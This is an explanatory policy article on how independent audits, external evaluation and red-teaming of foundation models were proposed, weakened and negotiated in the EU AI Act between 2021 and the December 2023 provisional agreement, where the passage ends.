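# Third-party audits of foundation models in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

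## What is a third-party audit of an AI model, and how does the EU make law?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers, among other things, the large models that companies use to build chatbots, coding assistants and other products. In 2023 the European Parliament called these foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and puts the most capable ones in an upper tier, GPAI models with systemic risk. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market.

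In a third-party audit, a body independent of the model's provider checks the provider's claims or compliance against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Financial auditors do something similar with company accounts. Since 2023, politicians, companies and campaigners have argued over whether EU law should require providers of the most capable models to undergo such audits. They have often treated "independent experts", "external evaluation" and "audit" as the same thing, but these arrangements differ considerably, mainly in how much control the provider has.

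### Four kinds of outside check

Four questions bring out the differences: who chooses the outsider, who pays, what the outsider may see, and who receives the result.

The lightest check is a consultation. Suppose a company asks a virologist to read its assessment of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The company picks the virologist, pays any fee and decides which documents to show. It can ignore the virologist's advice and does not have to disclose it to anyone else.

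An evaluator tests the model itself to learn what it can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. One method is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. The evaluator may be a private firm or a public institute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. They also report that developers who share non-public information with outsiders typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send queries and observe the answers, while "white-box" access extends to the model's inner workings.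 Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, consider black-box access insufficient for outside scrutiny.

An auditor needs a standard to reach a verdict. A test may show what share of hacking tasks a model completes, but without a criterion nobody can say whether that share is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's "activities, records, technologies, and claims". An audit can therefore cover more than the model, including how a company decides on a release or guards against theft. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for the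 public. They also want urgent work on alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company under audit pays the auditor. They write as advocates, and much of this is a proposal. Of their four levels of assurance, the lowest already matches the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible.

Finally, a regulator can examine the model with its own staff. Legislators decide which authority does this, so the provider has no say. Public money normally covers the cost, and the authority relies on legal powers rather than on a contract, as a private auditor would. It keeps the result and can follow it with orders or fines. However, Hartmann and colleagues do not count a state body as genuinely independent when it inspects systems that the state itself runs.

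| Outside check | Who chooses the outsider? | Who pays? | What may the outsider see? | Who receives the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consulted expert | The provider | The provider, if anyone | Whatever the provider shows | The provider |
| Evaluator | Usually the provider; a public institute works by agreement with it | The provider or the public institute | The model, from plain queries up to its internals, as the two sides agree | The provider; others if the agreement allows |
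| Auditor | Usually the provider, within any accreditation rules | Usually the provider | Records, staff and model, as far as the contract or the rules reach | The provider's board; regulator or public if the rules demand it |
| Regulator | Legislators | Normally the public | Whatever its legal powers cover | The authority itself |

Scholars disagree about which of these count as "third-party". Hartmann and colleagues say that a developer's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors such as the big accounting firms carry out second-party audits, and only organisations with no contractual tie to the developer, such as regulators, researchers, journalists and campaign groups, carry out third-party audits. They warn that contractors may cater to their clients, which they call "audit washing". Brundage and colleagues accept private auditors as third parties, subject to safeguards: disclosure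 of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies choosing a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

The wider definition is more practical for compulsory audits, as long as one checks who hired the auditor in each case. The stricter definition is clearer, but it would exclude almost any check that a law could require a company to buy, including the outside assessments that EU product law has long used.

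### How an EU law comes about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each settle their own position on the proposal. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then work out a common version in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both formally approve that version before it becomes law.

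This took a little over three years for the AI Act. The Commission made its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council unanimously adopted its position (its "general approach") on 6 December 2022. Parliament confirmed its position in a plenary vote on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue began immediately afterwards. These dates come from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 10 July 2023 that governments circulated to prepare for the second trilogue.

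The note's annex sets out the negotiations in a table with four columns: the Commission's text, Parliament's text, the Council's text and a draft agreement. Officials marked a row green once they had provisionally agreed on the wording, and yellow if final checks remained. They put some passages in square brackets or red because the wording depended on larger questions that were still open, including foundation models.

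The Presidency, which passes from one member state to another every six months, negotiates for the Council. It must ask the Permanent Representatives Committee, made up of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, for a revised mandate before going beyond the Council's agreed position. A large enough group of governments can therefore block a concession to Parliament that the negotiators would have accepted. A duty that appears only in Parliament's column is a bargaining position and binds nobody unless it reaches the final text.

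A sentence's legal force also depends on where in the text it appears. Articles contain the binding duties. Recitals are numbered explanations that come before the articles. Courts and authorities use them to interpret the law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Drafters often write the two as a pair. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Council's first compromise text, added a rule on general-purpose systems in a new Article 52a, with a new Recital 70a to accompany it. If legislators had mentioned outside testing only in a recital, a provider that skipped the testing would not have broken any rule.

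A code of practice is a document separate from the law that details how companies can meet their duties under the law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (28 November 2023) contains an early version of this arrangement. Under the compromise in that note, a provider could demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code that the Commission had approved. A provider that did not follow a code had to show the Commission some other adequate means of complying. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary, so a company can decline to sign a commitment to outside evaluation in the code, which it could not do if an article of the law required the evaluation.

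### Conformity assessment

EU law has long required manufacturers to establish that products meet legal requirements before sale, through a process called conformity assessment. For some products, the manufacturer does the checking and documents it, which is called "internal control". For others, a notified body must do the checking. A notified body is an outside organisation designated by a national authority. Toys, machinery and medical devices all fall under this family of laws, which the EU calls the New Legislative Framework.

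The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) extended the system to "high-risk" AI, which would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. If the AI was a safety component in a product that already needed an outside assessment, such as a medical device, that assessment would also cover the AI requirements. Providers of stand-alone systems in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, would check their own systems, a procedure called internal control, and then register them in an EU database. Authorities could investigate later. Among these systems, only those for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would need a third-party assessment. A substantial modification would require a new assessment.

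A notified body is an auditor by the four questions above. The provider chooses one of the designated bodies and pays its fee. The notified body may see confidential information and, where necessary, source code, and is legally bound to keep them secret. If the system passes, the provider gets a certificate.

The European Commission let the makers of most stand-alone systems assess their own products mainly because there were too few auditors. The rules were new, the sector was changing quickly and, in the Commission's words, "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Notified bodies would also need time to build up capacity. The 2020 consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and more than half of those who expressed a view on enforcement favoured self-assessment beforehand combined with enforcement afterwards. Support was especially strong among business associations. This is a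 rough gauge of opinion, because respondents chose to take part and only some addressed enforcement. Cost seems to have mattered less. The Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, between €3,000 and €7,500, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the system's value.

### General-purpose models in the 2021 proposal

All of this assumes that a product has a known purpose. The Commission classified AI systems as high-risk based on their "intended purpose", following product safety law. Software built to sort job applications has such a purpose, but a foundation model can sort job applications, write poems and debug code, and its developer may not foresee many of the ways customers will use it.

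Soon after Parliament's vote, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote in *A law for foundation models* that the old approach suited a toaster or a toy, but that a foundation model was "mouldable digital plasticine" and fell outside the proposal's scope (Zenner, 2023). *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, takes the same view and calls the proposal "a poor fit for foundation models". The two pieces overlap a good deal, and Bruegel's author thanks Zenner for his comments, so they count for less than two separate opinions. However, the proposal's own text supports them on this point.

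For example, a company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements because recruitment is on the list of sensitive areas. The company would have been responsible for training data and design choices it could not inspect, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, while the model's developer would not have been responsible, as Zenner pointed out. Recruitment software came under internal control, which meant that the company would have checked its own tool and no outsider would have had to examine either the tool or the underlying model.

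Governments in the Council of the EU saw the problem early and at first proposed exempting general-purpose systems. In the compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council treated these systems as having no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not have triggered any of the Act's requirements.

A year later the Council partly reversed its position. Its general approach of 6 December 2022, announced in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2022), would apply certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. The requirements would apply through an implementing act (secondary legislation that fills in the details of a law) rather than directly. The Commission would first hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment, then set out in the act how the requirements should be adapted to such systems.

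The Council fixed its position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before the public argument about foundation models had really begun. It entered the trilogues planning to settle the substance of the rules later, whereas Parliament wanted duties for foundation models in the law itself, in a new Article 28b.

### Timeline

The Council of the EU lists the dates of the December 2023 deal and the two steps in 2024 in its timeline of the Act.

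| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 29 November 2021 | The Council's first compromise text exempts general-purpose systems |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament confirms its position, including Article 28b; the first trilogue follows the same day |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement |
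| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for GPAI models |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of GPAI providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine GPAI providers takes effect |

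## What outside scrutiny did the European Parliament propose in 2023?

Parliament's Article 28b on foundation models mentioned independent experts twice. They could help a provider find and reduce a model's risks, and they could take part in testing it. Both times, they were only an example of an "appropriate" method, so a provider could have complied without them. An April 2023 draft would have made their involvement compulsory, but it did not describe an audit either.

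### The drafts of March and April

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the European Parliament's work as rapporteurs, the members (MEPs) who draft its position and negotiate it with the political groups. Parliament turned to foundation models late. Reuters (2023) reported that generative AI "did not feature prominently" in lawmakers' plans as recently as February, and that by mid-April MEPs were racing to update the rules. They postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April because of systems such as ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.

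The rapporteurs presented their first proposal on general-purpose AI on 14 March. The next day, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, a Fortune newsletter, that OpenAI would have to "submit to external audits of the system's performance, predictability, and safety". Meyer was summarising a report by the news site Euractiv and did not quote the proposal, so the phrase is weak evidence that the rapporteurs themselves used the word "audit".

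A month later, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), a leaked draft from mid-April, did not use the term "external audits". It would have required providers to achieve appropriate levels of the same properties that Meyer listed, "assessed through model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". Meyer was probably describing an earlier version of this clause. If so, the press was right that outsiders had to take part, but "external audits" overstated the requirement.

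The April draft also required providers to involve independent experts in identifying and reducing risks. The accompanying recital was looser, referring to testing "by competent evaluators", who could be a company's own staff. Other parts of the draft were stricter than anything in the final Article 28b. Before letting another business build on its model, a provider would have had to collect that business's contact details, an identity document and a promise to use the model lawfully. It would then have had to carry out random checks and report serious incidents to national authorities.

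By June the clauses on experts had changed as follows.

| Duty | Draft of April 2023 | Text adopted on 14 June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and reducing risks | "with the involvement of independent experts" | "with appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts" |
| Assessing performance, safety and other properties | "assessed through model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts" | "assessed through appropriate methods such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts" |
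| Checks on business customers | Required | Not in Article 28b |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Not in Article 28b |

The clumsy "such as with" in the first row looks like a late addition to the sentence. It was probably there by the committee vote in May, because the law firm Fieldfisher's (2023) summary of the committee text already mentioned "using appropriate methods" and experts who "can be consulted". Journalists paid more attention to other changes. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* called a change on generative AI the only significant last-minute change to the rules on general-purpose AI.

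### The two votes

The political groups agreed on a common position on 27 April (Agence Europe, *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*). The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees adopted it on 11 May with 84 votes in favour and 7 against (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*). The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023).

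These are large majorities, but MEPs were voting on the whole AI Act, including its bans on certain uses of AI. The totals don't show how many of them cared about outside experts or would have voted for a stronger clause.

### Article 28b(2), point by point

The text that the European Parliament adopted covered every foundation model, whatever its size and including those under open-source licences. The split into two tiers came only later, in the negotiations with the Council. Before putting a model on the market, the provider had to meet seven requirements:

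- (a) Show that it had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This is the first place where the independent experts appear. The provider also had to document the risks that remained after development because it could not mitigate them.
- (b) Use only datasets that it had subjected to appropriate governance, with checks on their sources and possible biases.
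- (c) Achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. The experts appear here for the second time, in connection with model evaluation.
- (d) Use applicable standards to cut energy use and waste, once those standards existed.
- (e) Write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that build on the model.
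- (f) Set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance.
- (g) Register the model in an EU database.

For registration, point (g) refers to a list in Annex VIII of the Act. In the April draft, that list included the model's capabilities and limitations, its performance on benchmarks, the computing power used in training and the "results of relevant internal and external testing". Researchers at Stanford University also found a duty to describe evaluation and testing in the June text, so the testing item seems to have survived in some form. But it only required providers to report tests, so a provider that had commissioned no external tests would have had none to describe.

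### An option or a duty?

Lawyers and campaigners soon disagreed about whether providers had to involve independent experts. The law firm Sidley told its clients in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that providers "may seek to rely on independent experts". Fieldfisher treated expert involvement as optional for risks but as part of the duty for testing. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, did not mention the experts, and its quotation from point (a) stops just before the passage about them. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, instead welcomed in *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to the rapporteurs, that Parliament's text "prescribes the involvement of independent experts" in both risk work and testing.

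The wording supports Sidley's reading. "Such as" introduces an example, so a rule to use appropriate methods, such as method X, also allows other appropriate methods. This is clear in point (a).

Point (c) probably doesn't require independent experts either, though it is a little less clear than point (a). Fieldfisher may have arrived at its split reading by treating "such as model evaluation" as an aside, so that the sentence requires appropriate methods *with the involvement of independent experts*. But no commas mark an aside, and the same wording in point (a) can hardly introduce anything but an example. The drafting history also counts against a duty, because the April draft had required the experts in both clauses, and the only apparent effect of adding "appropriate methods such as" was to loosen that requirement.

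The option to use outside evaluators would still have had some legal weight. Providers would have had to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including technical standards and the latest methods of assessment. If most leading developers used outside evaluators, a provider without any would have found it harder to defend its own methods as appropriate. This effect would have depended on industry practice and on standards that did not yet exist.

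### Was it an audit?

The text did not specify who would choose or pay the experts, so a provider that brought them in would have done both. It also gave the experts no right to see anything in particular. Their "involvement" could have meant an afternoon reviewing a draft risk assessment or several months of testing with access to the model's internals.

The proposal did not require the experts to write a report or send one to a regulator. The provider would have had to keep its technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years, but the article did not require that documentation to include the experts' findings. At most, the authorities would have seen the provider's own description of external tests in the EU database.

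Article 28b also did not define independence, so a former employee or a consultant with a long-standing contract might have qualified. Mozilla read the clause as a duty, but warned in its letter that it could become a "performative check-box exercise" without criteria for independence or for the experts' role. Elsewhere in the letter, Mozilla offered a usable definition when it said that the experts advising on benchmarks should be people "without current industry affiliation or vested interests".

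The Parliament's proposal did not require providers to get anyone's approval before selling a foundation model. They had to comply before release, but they assessed their own compliance, and registration only required them to file information.

Parliament used the vocabulary of auditing for high-risk AI systems but not for foundation models. In the Council of the EU's negotiating table of 7 July 2023, Parliament's column requires providers of high-risk systems to put them through a conformity assessment before sale. The adopted amendments refer to notified bodies and to "third-party conformity assessment" for the systems that need one. They also give "ex-post audits" as a reason for companies that use high-risk systems to keep logs.

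An auditor would also have lacked a standard to apply. Article 28b required "appropriate levels" of safety without defining them, and left the measuring methods to later standards and guidance. Fieldfisher thought the duties were so open to interpretation that authorities would struggle to establish the breach needed to impose a fine. In practice, providers could consult experts on risk and use outside evaluators for testing, but only if they wanted to and on their own terms.

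### How far were providers from complying?

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues published the Stanford assessment, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), one day after the plenary vote. They extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from Parliament's text and kept the 12 they could check from public information. Three of these concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment.

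Parliament had not specified what would count as compliance, so the researchers wrote their own scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement. They graded ten providers on their flagship models, out of 48 points. The two lead authors scored everything separately and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All four authors then discussed the scores and settled the final ones.

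BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project and the company Hugging Face, came first with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous ranked lowest, each with fewer than 10 points, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Scores depended heavily on how a model was released. Open releases scored well on disclosing data and computing resources, where the research group EleutherAI got 19 of 20 points. Closed releases scored better on deployment, where Google got 11 of 12.

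Many providers scored only 0 or 1 in four areas: evaluation and testing, copyright, energy use and risk mitigation. Providers rarely measured how robust their models were or how they performed when somebody tried to misuse them. Many listed risks, but relatively few disclosed what they had done about them and how well it worked. None explained which risks it had left unmitigated and why, although Parliament's text called for this.

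The scores measure disclosure rather than safety. A company that had tested its model thoroughly but told nobody would have scored as badly on testing as one that had done no tests. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that the ten requirements they left out include some of the most substantive, so full compliance would have been harder than the scores suggest. They devised the grading scales themselves, and a regulator might have graded differently.

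The researchers concluded that the 12 requirements were within reach. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 points out of 48, so on most requirements at least one of the two companies was already doing nearly everything the researchers looked for. This is good evidence that companies could have disclosed more, but much weaker evidence that they could have arranged meaningful outside assessment, because the researchers put the poor results on testing under the heading "absence of evaluation standards/auditing ecosystem". They urged the EU to give its enforcement agencies the technical staff and resources to judge foundation models. The shortage of qualified auditors that the Commission had cited in 2021 had evidently not eased for these models.

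## What happened to the proposal in the negotiations of late 2023?

On 17 October 2023, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed requiring companies to let outsiders test their most capable models. By 7 November, Spain's own draft apparently let companies use in-house testers instead, and the December agreement did not restore the requirement. The joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models dates from 18 November, eleven days after that draft.

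Much of this history comes from leaks. The Council has since published the presidency's notes of 17 October, 24 November and 28 November, so anyone can check their wording. The evidence for the early November drafts, the three governments' paper and a Commission compromise of 19 November consists of reports by journalists and law firms.

### Vetted testers in the October paper

The Commission had suggested two tiers two weeks before the Spanish paper. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, it orally proposed good practices for all foundation models and heavier duties for some, such as "evaluation or third-party audits ('red-teaming')", according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Open Future took this from a newsletter that quoted the news service Contexte, so the exact wording is third-hand. The quoted phrase also equates third-party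 audits with red-teaming.

On 17 October the presidency set out its own version in a note to the member states' ambassadors. The Council of the EU restricted the note's circulation, but Euractiv saw a copy and reported on it at the time. An annex described possible compromises with Parliament ("landing zones") that nobody had yet turned into legal text.

Providers of ordinary foundation models would have had to document their internal red-teaming, evaluate the model against standard benchmarks and let companies building on it test it. For "very capable" models, the presidency added "regular external red-teaming through vetted red-testers", before release and again if the provider retrained the model. A new AI Office inside the Commission would vet the testers, keep a register of them and receive their results. The same annex listed internal red-teaming for the lower tier, so the word "external"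 was evidently deliberate.

The register was modelled on the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Trusted flaggers are officially approved organisations, and platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content.

Auditors had a separate role once a very capable model was on the market, when there would be "regular compliance controls organised by the Office and carried out through independent auditors/researchers". These controls covered only the transparency duties, so the auditors would have checked a provider's documentation but not the safety of its model. Later in the annex, the presidency wrote that the Office "can involve" independent auditors or experts in these controls, which makes their participation optional, a qualification it did not attach to the outside red-teaming.

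This arrangement was much firmer than Parliament's Article 28b. The provider would still have picked its tester, but from an official list, and the regulator would have seen the results. The note did not specify who would pay the testers or how much of the model they could inspect. A provider would not have needed permission to release its model, but the Office could have suspended a model as a last resort.

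However, the duty would have applied to fewer companies than Article 28b. The presidency defined very capable models as those whose capabilities go beyond the current state of the art. It proposed using training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic), as a proxy for capability, with a threshold matched to the strongest models expected in 2024 or 2025. A provider whose model was above the threshold could argue that it did not belong in the tier, and the Office could, in exceptional cases, add a model that was below the threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, might have fallen outside this definition.

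The presidency also wanted to require the same external red-teaming for general-purpose systems used "at scale" in the EU, provisionally defined as those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) urged negotiators to reject this tier.

### From the October trilogue to the November drafts

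Negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk systems when they met on 24 October, the Council of the EU recorded a month later. They also discussed possible compromises on foundation models but reached no agreement.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) was more hopeful, writing that a deal on tiers had seemed close and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules covering every foundation model. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted that nobody had defined a "high-impact" model, the new name for the upper tier, and that Parliament's representatives opposed a management fee to finance the AI Office. The presidency had suggested paying for the Office's extra staff through levies on providers in the upper tiers, so this opposition left the Office, which was supposed to vet the testers, without an agreed source of money.

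According to Taylor Wessing, the presidency's draft legal text of 5 November would have required providers of the most powerful models to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and meet "auditing obligations". Taylor Wessing did not specify who would do the auditing. Parliament and the presidency also disagreed about which models these rules should cover. The presidency wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself. Euractiv reported that on 8 November the offices of Parliament's two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, sent MEPs a response to the draft with a first set of criteria.

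On 7 November the presidency also proposed rules on supervision. The Commission would have exclusive power to investigate providers and could demand access to their models. High-impact models would undergo adversarial evaluations "by internal or qualified external red teams", according to *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a note of the same date from the law firm Akin.

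Akin's sentence is a little confusing because it describes the Commission, rather than the provider, as having to use the red teams. An unsigned and undated summary, *EU's AI Governance Framework Takes Shape*, explains more clearly that the team could come from "the provider itself" or from outside. For outside testing, the Commission could designate vetted red-teamers, who would need expertise and independence from model providers. The presidency had therefore kept October's register, but a company could avoid it by testing in-house.

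The same summary describes audits by the Commission to check a provider's compliance or to follow up a safety warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission could carry out these audits itself or delegate them to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers. They would get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model. Outsiders could still examine a model under this draft, but mostly after something had prompted the Commission to send them.

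### The breakdown among the governments

Two days later the negotiations stalled over whether the law should regulate foundation models at all. Taylor Wessing reported that France, Germany and Italy in particular turned against the plan at a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications on 9 November, under pressure from national AI companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

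The opposition included more than three governments. In *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, a mid-November report for the news agency Agence Europe, Mangin wrote that "several Member States, including France and Germany", wanted the law to address the risks of AI systems and not of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy had leverage because of their size. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council, and these three represent nearly half, so they needed only one ally.

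Parliament was already considering a concession. On 15 November, Benifei said that moving the rules out of the law and into later implementing acts might unblock the talks, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

### The French-German-Italian non-paper

On Saturday 18 November, the three governments circulated a non-paper, an unofficial document setting out their negotiating position. Reuters quoted from it in a report that Inquirer Technology published as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

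They started from the principle that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They thought the risks came from how people use AI systems, so the law should set rules for the products that companies build on a model. This was close to the Commission's 2021 reasoning about intended purpose.

The governments also opposed "un-tested norms" for the models themselves. Instead they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in line with the principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process on AI. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. These would follow "best practices within the developers community". A governance body could help write guidelines and check "the application of model cards".

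France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to face no sanctions at first. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), the three governments would consider a system of sanctions only after systematic infringements of the code and a "proper" analysis and impact assessment of what had gone wrong. They also saw European technical standards as a way to adapt to later developments.

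Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology "to play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economics ministry, more cautiously described the plan as a balance between opportunities and risks in an area that nobody had yet defined.

The objection to untested norms had some force. The presidency had acknowledged in October that knowledge of systemic risks was "still evolving" and that tools for predicting and measuring the capabilities of such models did not yet exist. Spain concluded that independent people should probe the models while the science developed, but the three governments concluded that developers should write the norms themselves. Their governance body would have examined a company's written account of its model. In their reports, Reuters and Agence Europe mention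 no outsider who would have tested the model itself.

Their argument about applications is weaker, because it would again make the maker of a recruitment tool built on GPT-4 responsible for a model it did not control. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* makes the same objection and adds that some risks arise while the model is being developed, however it is later used. It is also not obvious which application a regulator should address when the worry is that a model could help any user do something dangerous.

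### Replies from Parliament and from researchers

An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war", but negotiators publicly continued to look for a compromise. The Commission circulated one on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and kept the tiers, with computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk. All providers would write model cards, and those in the upper tier would have extra monitoring duties. Non-binding codes of practice would explain how to comply. Taylor Wessing thought the text "significantly softened" the regulation and noted that it did not mention sanctions.

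Spain was also willing to change the rules for foundation models. Carme Artigas, its state secretary for digitalisation and AI, said negotiators should be open to changes as long as they preserved the transparency requirements, according to IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023). Transparency requirements oblige a provider to document and disclose information about its model, but not to let anyone else test it, so Artigas's condition did not protect the outside testing that the Spanish presidency had proposed a month earlier.

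Leading MEPs made a counter-proposal within days of the non-paper, as Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’* reports. Council and Parliament negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes an open letter in which researchers, think tanks and civil society groups supported the presidency. The signatories pointed out that other efforts to manage the risks of foundation models, such as the G7 code of conduct and the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, were not regulation, while the EU could enforce rules. They called the Spanish approach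 balanced and saw it as a refinement of Parliament's cross-party position.

The dispute at the time was mainly over whether to impose binding duties or rely on voluntary codes, and the signatories were defending binding duties. It was less about whether a company's own staff could carry out the tests. If the accounts of the 7 November draft are right, the approach the signatories endorsed probably already allowed that.

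### The Council's mandate of 1 December

According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models at Stanford University, Parliament was insisting on requirements by the end of November, and the Commission had proposed two tiers. The Council was split between the Spanish presidency, which also wanted two tiers, and the three governments, which wanted self-regulation.

The presidency needed a new mandate from the ambassadors before the last trilogue. In a note of 28 November, the Council of the EU presented a text that the presidency described as containing "only very limited obligations". Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it using standardised, up-to-date protocols. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks and help to draw up codes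 of practice. None of these duties required the involvement of a third party, and the text included no separate duty to carry out adversarial testing, the broader name for red-teaming.

The negotiated text dropped the register of vetted testers and mentioned outside testing only in an annex on technical documentation. Providers would describe their measures for "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing" only "where applicable", so a company that had done none could presumably have left the item blank.

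The Commission's own powers were stronger. It could evaluate a model already on the market if the documents it had obtained were insufficient or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk. It could "appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf", provided they were independent of any AI provider. A company that refused access would risk a fine, although the presidency had left the percentage of turnover blank. The October paper had proposed regular controls, but now the Commission would act only when it saw a reason, and it did not have to use outside experts.

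The presidency also defined the upper tier differently. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. It dropped the separate tier for systems used at scale, but a model could also qualify for the systemic-risk category based on scale of use, if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach just before the ambassadors met, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reports that the ambassadors nevertheless approved a revised mandate on 1 December. It is unclear how much of the 28 November text each government was content with, because the presidency had only asked them how flexible they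 could be on parts of it.

### The agreement of 8–9 December

The final trilogue began on 6 December and ended in a provisional agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December. Time was short because Belgium would take over the presidency in January and the European elections in June 2024 would bring in a new Parliament. Eunews reported that foundation models were "the real hurdle" on the opening day, while Artigas repeated that the important thing was to reach a political agreement.

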